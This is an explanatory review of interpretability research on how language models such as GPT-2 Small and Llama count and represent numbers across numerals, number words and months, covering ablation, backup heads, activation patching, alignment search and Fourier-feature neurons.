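The numeral circuit keeps only 48% of the performance on number words, while the number-word circuit keeps 87% on numerals. Counting in number words therefore seems to need nearly everything that counting in numerals needs, plus some extra heads. We would expect this if the model handles number words using the numeral circuit, with the extra heads converting between the two.

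A more mundane explanation also fits. GPT-2 Small is worse at counting in words and can't count past "twenty". A task that a model barely manages may need more of the model to be intact. The number-word circuit also has five more heads than the numeral circuit, which could help it on any list.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The month and numeral circuits are almost the same size, yet the first keeps 44% on numerals and the second gets 114% on months. (Scores above 100% are possible because some of the components that were replaced normally push against the right answer.)

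The month results also show that a head's presence in a task's circuit is weak evidence that the task needs it. Five heads in the month circuit are missing from the numeral circuit, yet the model continues months better with the numeral circuit than with the month circuit. It can therefore do without those five as long as it has the right other heads.

### Head 0.1 and the problem of backups

Lan and colleagues also removed components one at a time, from the circuits and from the whole model. The table gives the loss when each head was removed from the whole model and, in brackets, the loss when it was removed from that list's circuit.

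| Component removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | 5% (44%) | 92% (79%) | 30% (52%) |
| Head 1.5 | 14% (28%) | 38% (19%) | 13% (not in circuit) |
| Head 4.4 | 13% (33%) | 52% (34%) | 54% (73%) |
| Head 7.11 | 47% (42%) | 62% (45%) | 47% (45%) |
| Head 9.1 | 9% (35%) | 30% (28%) | 44% (43%) |
| MLP 0 | 63% | 96% | 85% |
| MLP 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where removing head 0.1 barely affects the model's ability to continue numerals but nearly eliminates its ability to continue number words. Earlier research identified 0.1 as a head that detects repeated tokens, and Lan and colleagues suspect that it responds to the repeated "born in". That can't fully explain the difference, because the prompts repeat those words equally often whichever list they contain.

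Part of the difference comes from the model's general weakness with number words. Removing any of the five heads in the table, or any of the model's 12 MLP layers, lowers the score more for number words than for numerals. The scale of the score also contributes a little. In the similar prompts that L and colleagues used, the right answer led by 4.6 logits for numerals and 3.4 for number words, so losing one logit would lower the score by 22% for numerals and 29% for number words. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gap between 5% and 92%.

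The figures in brackets suggest another reason. Removing head 0.1 lowers performance by 44% when the components outside the numeral circuit are already gone, but by only 5% in the whole model, so something outside the circuit seems to compensate. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup paths for numerals. If so, head 0.1 might do the same job for both lists, and number words might just lack a backup.

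Backup heads are a known problem in the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in GPT-2 Small, where three heads are largely responsible for writing the right name. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together caused 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each group separately.

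A backup may do almost nothing until the main heads are gone, so removing it from an intact model can make it look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head u twice, once with a main set S in place and once without it:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

They tested this on the eight known backup heads, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Ranking heads by growth scored 0.94, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60. The same measurement could settle the question about head 0.1. Researchers would remove that head, calculate the growth of every other head for numerals and for number words, and look for heads that take over only with numerals.

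The word "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is usually the wrong picture. They worked with four models that had to judge statements true or false, and varied the output of one or two neurons that carry much of the judgement. Call the strength of their signal λ. At λ = 1 the neurons behave normally, at λ = 0 they are halfway between their values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and at λ = −1 they have the value for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

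contribution(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope always pushes against the signal. When the signal weakens, the push weakens too, which looks like repair even though no component has switched on.

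On this view, zero ablation and mean ablation both set λ to a value that the experimenter hasn't chosen and that can differ between prompts. For head 0.1, the average output over scrambled numerals could be close to the normal output, while the average over scrambled number words is far from it. Replacing the head's output with its average would then be a small change for numerals and a drastic one for number words. Measuring the loss over a range of λ for each list would show whether this happened.

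### The same heads in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using bare lists with no names in between. The tokenizer splits "10" into two tokens, so the numerals went up only to 9. The resulting circuits had 80 to 100 components each, and three heads stood out.

| Head removed from the circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
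| 5.25 | −29% | −21% | −13% |
| 16.0 | −27% | −14% | −14% |
| 20.17 | −57% | −40% | −27% |

Like head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, head 5.25 attends between list items only when they are in order. Head 20.17 resembles 9.1 because it attends to the latest item and favours the next one. The researchers could not tell what head 16.0 does. Two models from different developers seem to have similar parts, though the evidence is again largely attention patterns.

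The paper also tests whether these heads matter beyond plain counting. Removing all the heads in any one of the three circuits ruined 96–100% of continuations of lists that go up by 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100, and 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing 100 random heads ruined 3–28% of the lists, 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions.

The effects are large, but the intervention is crude. Each set contains 80 to 90 heads, about 8% of the total, and the researchers zeroed them all at once. The random sets were slightly larger but not matched by layer, so they may have contained fewer heads from layers where any loss is harmful. The researchers also didn't test a task unrelated to numbers or lists, such as grammar, so we can't tell how much of the damage is specific to counting.

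One-digit addition gives some reason to doubt that each set of heads handles a particular format. If it did, removing the numeral heads should do the most damage when the sum is written in numerals. But removing them ruined 62% of the answers, while removing the month heads ruined 92%. This is easier to explain if removing so many heads does a lot of general damage.

A gentler test is to remove only the three main heads. On prompts such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", this made 37% of 43 previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for removing three random heads. For that prompt, the model answered November instead of May. On questions about dates some number of days ahead, the figures were 24% and 9%. One answer changed from September 14th to September 12th. The effects are smaller than before, but a near miss looks more like a counting error than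 a broken model.

The Spanish results are similarly appealing but rest on even less data. Removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 stopped the model from continuing "uno dos tres", while removing any other single head usually didn't. But the model could still continue "seis siete ocho" after losing a single head, and failed only when the researchers removed a larger set. They tested removal on only these two Spanish number-word prompts. The model had trouble with others even when intact, and continued "dos tres cuatro cinco" with the numeral "6". The results show that some heads matter in both languages, but two prompts are too few to establish that the model counts the same way in Spanish and English.

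### Comparing with random heads

Xu's test of possible successor heads also included random heads, but took them from the same layers as the selected ones. In each of three models, Xu removed the five heads selected by attention pattern, then ten random sets of five others. The models had to continue five-item lists.

| Model | Accuracy before | Change without the selected heads | Change without random heads in the same layers |
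|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 79% | −38 points | −21 ± 30 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81% | −81 points | −58 ± 18 points |
| OLMoE | 76% | −2 points | −21 ± 32 points |

The number after ± is the standard deviation across the ten random sets. Removing five selected heads took OLMo's accuracy from 81% to zero, but the control shows that removing any five heads from the same layer also does enormous harm. All five were in the first layer, where heads help to process the incoming tokens. In Pythia, removing random heads caused about half as much loss on average as removing the selected ones, but the worst random set lowered accuracy by 73 points, nearly twice as much as the selected heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads did more harm than removing the selected ones.

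Xu ran the same test on Pythia, using prompts that call for a year later than a given one. Removing the five selected heads lowered the score by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it at all. The selected heads were spread over five later layers, so general damage from removing heads didn't hide the difference.

However, the selected heads may not be successor heads. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one, so it wasn't behaving like a successor head. A better test would select heads by successor score and use the same controls.

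Removing the previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 58 points on these lists but by only 6 points on the task with years, and it raised accuracy by 26 points on indirect objects. These heads might help the model detect that each item is one step after the one before it, though Xu did not test that explanation.

None of this is direct evidence about "nine" and "ten", because Xu included no ordinary number words. The lengths of the lists imply that 94 of the 118 sequences were numerals, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects numerals, and results for "Monday" or "third" could be very different.

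Removing a different task's circuit is a stricter comparison than removing random heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) made both kinds of comparison in several models, for six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles, indirect objects and science questions. At the level of heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's circuit did more damage than removing random components in most cases. But with one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

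This is because the circuits share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Li and Subramani list the paper by Lan and colleagues among those that treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. The objection applies most clearly to MLP 0 in GPT-2 Small. Removing it severely hurts performance on all three lists, but probably because it does early processing for all text.

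The objection is weaker for the attention heads. The indirect-object circuit that Lan and colleagues used contains every MLP layer, including MLP 9, and still scores below zero on all three lists, so the MLP layers can't continue the lists without suitable heads. In the published lists of heads, only two of the indirect-object circuit's 26 heads are also in the numeral circuit, about as many as expected by chance. The numeral and number-word circuits share 13 heads, an overlap that is hard to explain by parts that every task uses. However, this comparison covers only one unrelated task, whose circuit came from earlier work that used a different method.

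### Separate tables in the same head

Even if better controls confirm that head 9.1 is necessary for counting in numerals, number words and months but not for unrelated tasks, the model might not have a shared number code. The head could be using a separate lookup table for each list, which could also explain a high successor score.

It is easy to construct such a head. Let r(t) be the direction in which the head detects the token t, and let w(u) be the output that raises the score of the token u. Its output-value matrix could be

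W = Σ r(t)ᵀ · w(next(t))

with one term for each item that has a successor. If the directions r(t) all have length one and are at right angles to each other, then "nine" retrieves only w("ten"), "9" retrieves only w("10"), and "September" retrieves only w("October"). Nothing inside the head represents what the three have in common. This is simple association, stored three times in one place.

Each head in GPT-2 Small passes its information through 64 dimensions, so W can hold up to 64 independent terms of this kind, which is enough for the 33 needed by the three lists in the earlier toy count. A longer list, such as the numerals to 99, would not fit exactly, although approximate storage might still rank the right answer first.

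In a head with a shared code, r("nine"), r("9") and r("September") would instead overlap in a direction that represents nine, and a single link would lead from that direction to ten. Ablation can't distinguish this design from one with a separate table for each list, because it replaces the head's entire output and so reduces performance on all three lists in both cases. Even equal losses on every list wouldn't show that the code is shared, since three equally important tables would produce them too.

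A single attention head can do several jobs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer that has different functions in different contexts, and concludes that ablation can show that a head is important without showing what it does. Functions can also be spread over several heads, as were about a quarter of the attention units learned by the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). If a genuine "next" operation is spread out in the same way, removing any single head might barely affect it.

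Overlap in single neurons is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap in heads or MLP layers, since a neuron has much less room for separate tables for numerals and number words. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) ranks neurons in GPT-J, an older open model, by their effect on the answers to arithmetic questions. Of the 400 most important neurons for questions in numerals, half were also among the top 400 for questions in number words. The overlap with a task that only required retrieving a number from the text was 22–23%, and chance would give about 10%. So the two formats share far more than having a number as the answer. But half of the top neurons differed, and the study tested arithmetic rather than counting.

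Naganna and colleagues tested a set of neurons in Llama-3 models that were important for arithmetic in equations, word problems and Python code. In one experiment they removed those neurons, and in another they kept them and replaced the rest with averages. They conclude that the set is both necessary and sufficient for the late stages of the calculation. It is sufficient only in a narrow sense, because they left all the attention heads and the earlier MLP layers intact. The three formats also differed in wording and layout, so the experiments don't compare "nine" with "9".

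Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two formats in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They gave five models sums such as "2 * 1 + 3" and the same sums in words, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer. The two formats gave similar circuits. The circuit was different when the models only had to spell out the expression without calculating. This is good evidence that the circuit depends on the task more than on the symbols in the prompt. But the same connection can carry different kinds of information for "three" and "3", so the argument about separate tables applies here too.

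Ablation is better at finding differences than at proving that two processes are the same. Suppose removing a component affects a model's handling of number words but not numerals. If backup components and badly chosen replacements can be ruled out as explanations, the model can't be using the same mechanism for both formats from start to finish. Head 0.1 may be such a component. But if every list needs the same component, that component could still be doing something different for each list.

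Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, where they found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a text is left to write. The heads are active both when the prompt asks for a sentence of a given length and when the model has to infer a length from earlier strings of letters. Removing the heads could have shown only that both tasks need them, so the researchers tested whether the heads use the same information in both by comparing the states that the heads read. States for longer requested sentences best matched those for proportionally longer strings, with an r² of at least 0.93. When the researchers copied states from prompts with shorter strings into prompts with longer ones, the model usually predicted an end near the shorter length.

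## Moving a number from one prompt to another

Dunefsky and colleagues learned more by copying states between prompts than they could have by removing heads. Removing a head usually just makes the answer worse or leaves it unchanged, whereas copying a state should change the answer to a specific new one that the researcher can predict. If a model uses the same number code for several formats, copying a number from one text into another should produce the answer that fits the new combination.

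### How activation patching works

Researchers call this copying activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a simple procedure, which would look like this for counting:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "three four five", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a destination prompt, such as "seven eight nine", but overwrite one activation at "nine" with the saved activation from "five".
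3. See how much the scores of "six" and "ten" have changed.
4. Repeat this for other heads, layers and tokens.

How much the result shows depends on what the researcher copied. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always produces "six", because the model computes the next word from that vector alone. Copying a small part of the stream, or copying at an early layer, is more informative.

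The choice of prompts matters too, because patching only detects components that handle a difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model stores the language, while copying from "The Louvre is in" shows where it stores the landmark. For the counting prompt "seven eight nine", copying from "7 8 9" would change the format and keep the number, while copying from "three four five" would change the number and keep the format.

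Patching from a bad run into a good one tests whether an activation is necessary for the right answer, and patching from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the answer, patching a bad activation into one of them leaves the answer intact, because the other still works, but patching a good activation into either one repairs a bad run. If the model needs both heads, one bad activation breaks the answer and one good activation isn't enough to restore it. Copying good activations into a bad run is therefore worth trying when researchers suspect a backup, as with head 0.1 in GPT-2 Small.

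A predicted change is stronger evidence than a loss of performance because a model can fail in many ways. Damage to early text processing, grammar or the scale of the residual stream could lower the score of "ten". Such damage would very rarely raise the score of "six" with one source prompt and the score of "four" when the source prompt is "one two three". Each new source prompt adds another prediction that could turn out wrong.

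Wrong predictions can also be informative. When Zhu and colleagues copied the state at the end of 9999 into a sum, the answer changed as if they had copied only the last digit. They would not have learned this by removing the state.

One weakness of patching is that it combines parts of two runs into a state the model might never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this problem.

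### Distributed alignment search

A number probably takes up only a few directions in a residual stream that also carries the format, the grammar and much else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to copy.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation. For "two months after April", the steps might be to turn April into 4, add 2 and turn 6 into June. The researcher then picks one variable, such as the starting month, and looks for the part of the stream that holds it. If h_o is the state in the original prompt and h_c is the state in the prompt that supplies the new value, the patched state is

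h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors. Rᵀh_c and Rᵀh_o are the positions of the two states along those vectors. The formula replaces the original positions with the new ones and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. The original answers are April and June, so copying an answer from one prompt to the other could not produce December.

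Geiger and colleagues show why the directions matter with a network of two neurons that calculates "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It stores p and q separately, but along axes rotated 20 degrees from those of h₁ and h₂, so patching a single neuron can wrongly suggest that it has no separate value for p. Suppose p is 0 and q is 1, and we try to change p to 1 by copying h₁ from a run where both are 1. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Copying the value along the p axis instead gives the right answer, "true".

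The score for this method is the interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short:

interchange accuracy = pairs where the patched model gives the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that each possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm.

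High scores can be misleading, because training searches for directions that produce the desired answer. Testing on new pairs guards against memorisation, but the subspace may still hold something other than the variable it seems to hold. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace with a perfect score for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". When they looked more closely, the subspace held only the identities of the two words. Similarly, a subspace that acts like 14 might hold only 6 and 8 separately, and a later layer might add them.

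### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". The sums contained only numerals, but every calendar and clock question spelled out the number to add.

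They found that the model first works out 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18. The table gives interchange accuracy for the two inputs just before that MLP and for the answer just after it. The subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096.

| Task | Starting item, before | Number to add, before | Answer, after |
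|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The scores come from 512 test pairs per task, all made from prompts that the model answers correctly. The low scores for the inputs of ordinary sums suggest that the model has already partly merged the two numbers by that point.

After the layer-18 MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 points. The model is therefore probably no longer storing 6 and 8 separately, because if it were, the researchers could still have swapped one of them.

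The result also counts against the idea that the model moves around the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues could find the circle at the token for the starting month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22–25, well after the addition. The model also answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger and the answer fell in the next year. If it were moving around a circle, three months after November should be no harder than three months after January.

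### Patching between sums and calendar questions

If the model adds 6 and 8 to find the month six months after August, its state after layer 18 should contain the same number as its state for "6+8=". To test this, the researchers copied states between the two kinds of prompt. They used both tasks' answer directions together, but had trained each task's set separately, so training had not selected them for success across tasks.

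Copying from "6+8=" into any months question should produce February. For sums of up to two full cycles, at least 40% of such patches gave the predicted answer in each of the three cyclic tasks (months, weekdays and hours). Guessing would be right about 8% of the time for months, 14% for weekdays and 4% for hours. For months, the patched model was about as accurate as the unpatched one, so most of the failures probably come from the model's usual difficulty turning large sums into months.

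The reverse patch, from months into sums, produced the predicted number over 60% of the time. Copying from "six months after August" made the model answer 14, and copying from questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. The patch never made the model more likely to write a month. The model therefore writes a copied number as a month in a months question and as a numeral in a sum, as we would expect if it stores the number separately from the format of the answer.

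The 60% figure counts answers that are too high by 100 as successes. The patch also raised the probability of the right number plus 100, and sometimes the model wrote 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are small. The Fourier features they found would allow this confusion because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every cycle.

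The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers copied its state from months questions it had answered incorrectly into an addition prompt, the correct total (30 in this example) appeared 63% of the time. So in many of these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to find the month.

The total also can't be just a position in the list of months, because the model adds an amount to August and gets fourteen, and there are only twelve months. Earlier experiments with months, by contrast, could show only a shared position.

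The evidence for weekdays is messier. The patching results fit best if Monday counts as 5, while another experiment works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, which they didn't have to do for months or hours, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Setting the sum directly

Feucht and colleagues also changed the total without copying it from another prompt. They trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the total's position on each Fourier cycle, then used the probes' directions to write a different total into the calendar questions. For a target n and a cycle of period T, the new position is

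(αr · cos(2πn/T), αr · sin(2πn/T))

Here r is the distance from the centre of the cycle before the edit, and α is a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so setting the total to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Steering moved probability to the intended answer in every task, averaged over all prompts. The probes' training included no months, weekdays or hours, so this is good evidence that the cycles found in sums also matter in calendar questions.

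However, the researchers needed a scaling factor of 10, so the edited signal was ten times as far from the centre as the normal one. Levy and Geva had to amplify their digit circles even more. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" but largely failed in "three months after January". The researchers conclude that the cycles at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers do. The model might also carry the total in some other form, and such a large edit could have effects that the normal signal doesn't.

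### The 28 neurons that add

To find what does the addition, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose outputs pointed largely along the answer directions. They found 28 for ordinary sums, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. All but one of the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
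|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

In the last column, the researchers set all other neurons in layer 18 to zero but left the other layers and the attention heads intact. This did so little harm that the losses without the 28 neurons are unlikely to have been just general damage. Most of the new addition errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

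Each neuron fires in a repeating pattern as the total increases, and writes to the Fourier cycle with the same period. Neurons in Llama models have two input vectors, a gate vector g and an up vector u. With h as the state that the layer reads, a neuron's activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for large negative inputs. For about 17 of the 28 neurons, one vector mainly reads the starting item and the other mainly reads the number to add. One neuron's gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, while its up vector responds to added numbers that are one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven.

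Multiplying the two is useful because of a rule in trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

The position of a sum on a cycle depends on products of the positions of the two numbers, and a neuron with two inputs can compute these products directly. The researchers suggest that the split helps the model combine information this way, although no single neuron computes the whole formula.

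The cycles work together on questions such as "What time will it be four hours after 18:00?" On each cycle, adding the angles for 18 and 4, and subtracting 360° if necessary, gives the angle for 22.

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for the sum | Totals below 100 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
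| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22, 72 |

Only 22 fits all five rows. The period-20 cycle can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, and the period-50 cycle can't distinguish it from 72, but the two cycles together can. On each cycle, several neurons write arrows of different lengths and directions. Feucht and colleagues plotted these arrows in the actual model for the four shorter periods and found that they add up to an arrow pointing roughly towards 22.

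The short cycles help the model distinguish neighbouring totals. Just two neurons handle the period-2 cycle. When the researchers removed both, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

This is the best evidence so far that a large language model computes with a number that several formats share. However, the experiments cover only one model and only questions that require counting forwards. They also don't explain how the model gets from 14 to February.

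### Heuristic neurons

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of neurons in Llama models. It argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some possible answers. For "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, to particular remainders or to the size of one input. No single rule gives the answer, but 158 scores highest because enough of them favour it.

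To find these neurons, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt with a different answer. If r is the original answer, r′ is the other prompt's answer, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after patching, the effect is

E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

The first term raises a neuron's score for making the other answer more likely, and the second raises it for making the original, correct answer less likely. A neuron can therefore get a high score through the second term alone. Halving the correct answer's probability adds as much to the score as doubling the other answer's, even if the other answer only rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

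About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of Llama-3-8B's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums where the rule applied, and lowered it less on other sums. The rules therefore predict which sums are most affected by removing neurons.

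Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. They also describe the rules as unrelated, whereas Feucht and colleagues describe groups of neurons that work together on each cycle. Some of this difference may be in how they describe the neurons. A neuron that fires when the total leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is a heuristic neuron when viewed alone, but it is also one of several arrows on the period-5 cycle. A neuron that responds only to results from 150 to 180 is harder to describe as part of a cycle.

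### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

Researchers found the heuristic neurons using sums written in symbols, so it was unclear whether a model uses the same neurons when a sum is worded differently. Naganna and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B with symbolic equations, word problems and Python code. Accuracy can depend heavily on the format. Llama-3.2-1B got 73% of multiplications right in code but only 21% in symbols.

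The researchers ranked neurons by their effect in each format and kept those near the top of all three rankings. The rankings overlapped most when the researchers compared only the top 50–100 neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, so the most important neurons seem to be the ones that the formats share.

The main experiment used sums that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. The researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. There were three conditions:

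| Condition | What the researchers copied |
|---|---|
| Matched | Shared neurons, from a run with the same two numbers |
| Mismatched | Shared neurons, from a run with different numbers |
| Random | Randomly chosen neurons, as many as in the shared set |

In Llama-3-8B, matched copying into the symbolic format corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, with lists of about 50 neurons per layer. It corrected 80–85% of errors in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the source was a word problem, but the results from code were less consistent. Copying random neurons corrected almost no errors. The two smaller models showed the same overall pattern.

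The paper's written results report no numbers for the mismatched condition, which is the most informative of the three. In the matched condition, the late neurons in the successful run may already carry the answer, so copying them could simply supply "15" to a run that had failed to produce it. In the mismatched condition, the failed run should give the other sum's answer if the copied neurons carry a result. If it gave its own correct answer instead, the neurons would be doing something more general, such as causing later layers to process the text as arithmetic.

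Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors come from different activations in a shared circuit, not separate circuits. The experiment supports this for the last stage, because an answer from code or a word problem works in the symbolic format without translation. But the errors probably arise before that stage, and the experiment doesn't show how similar the earlier stages are.

The shared neurons also tend to have similar roles in each format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons that had a label in any format belonged to exactly the same types of rule in all three, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The average for all four operations was 31%, so many neurons gain or lose a type of rule when the format changes.

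### Counting in small networks

Language models learn from text full of numbers, so it is hard to tell whether they would form a number code without them. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a task with no numerals or number words. The network reads between 1 and 20 tokens, then a signal, and must write the same number of response tokens and stop.

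Many of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carried all information forward in a single state. In recurrent networks that used different tokens for reading and writing, distributed alignment search found a count that went up while the network read and down while it wrote. Copying that count from one run into another changed when the network stopped, as predicted.

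Correlation was misleading in one of these networks. Two of its 20 neurons followed the count closely, but copying their values into another run produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time. Copying along a single learned direction, which drew on many neurons, worked 83% of the time.

The count was less exact than a variable in a computer program. Copying failed more often for large counts and when the old and new counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues compare this to how people are less accurate with large numbers, though the networks had also practiced more with small ones.

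A high interchange accuracy doesn't settle which algorithm a network uses. Standard alignment search uses directions at right angles to each other. When the researchers allowed other angles, they got interchange accuracies above 95% for two different algorithms in the same networks. One algorithm has a single count that goes up and then down, and the other has two counts that both go up. The single count equals the difference between the two, so a flexible enough method can find either.

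Small transformers solved the task differently. The researchers replaced the whole state of a two-layer transformer at the latest token, just after the first layer, with a state from a different run. In 96% of cases, the swap did not change the network's behavior, because the network recalculated the count from all the earlier tokens at each step instead of keeping a running count. It added roughly 1 for each token to be counted and subtracted roughly 1 for each response, although some networks also relied partly on the tokens' positions.

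This is because a transformer can pass an updated count to the next token only by using another attention layer, so a running count over twenty tokens needs about twenty layers. The limit disappears if the network can write down its progress and read it back. Counting aloud does this, since the "three" in "one two three" records the count so far.

### Sums and recited lists

None of these experiments tests a pretrained language model on "one two three". Feucht and colleagues tested sums and calendar questions, Nikankin and colleagues tested sums, Naganna and colleagues tested sums in several formats, and Grant and colleagues trained networks that had no number words.

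The difference may matter because "Six months after August" contains two inputs and an instruction to combine them, so the model brings both to the last token and adds them there. In "One two three", there is no instruction to add, and the number to increase is already at the last token. The list is also one of the most common sequences in English, while phrases like "twenty months after October" are rare. A model could have a good number code for calendar questions and still continue "one two three" with "four" because it has memorized the sequence. We don't know whether the layer-18 neurons help produce "four".

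## How a number becomes a word at the output

A model that has worked out the next number still has to write it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves open how Llama-3.1-8B turns a total of 14 into February, and counting in words needs a similar step. After "seven eight nine", something has to make the model write "ten" rather than "10" or "tenth", which express the same number.

### Where the format could come from

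The simplest possibility is that number and format just add up. Suppose each token's output vector (its part of the unembedding matrix) is roughly a number part plus a format part. "Ten" would be ten plus word, and "10" would be ten plus numeral. If the final state contains both ten and word, unembedding gives "ten" the highest score, and no component has to convert "10" into "ten". In a made-up case where a matching number is worth 3 and a matching format is worth 2, the scores would be:

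| Token | Number | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| "10" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "tenth" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "nine" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Among these four tokens, softmax would give "ten" a probability of 76%. If the format reached the state a few layers later than the number, the three tokens for ten would have nearly equal scores until then, and small differences would determine which of them scored highest.

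Late layers might instead convert one format into another. A neuron in a late MLP could respond when the state represents both the number ten and a context where a number word should come next, and then add the output vector of "ten". The model would need a neuron like this for every number word, so it might have one for "ten" but not for "seventeen".

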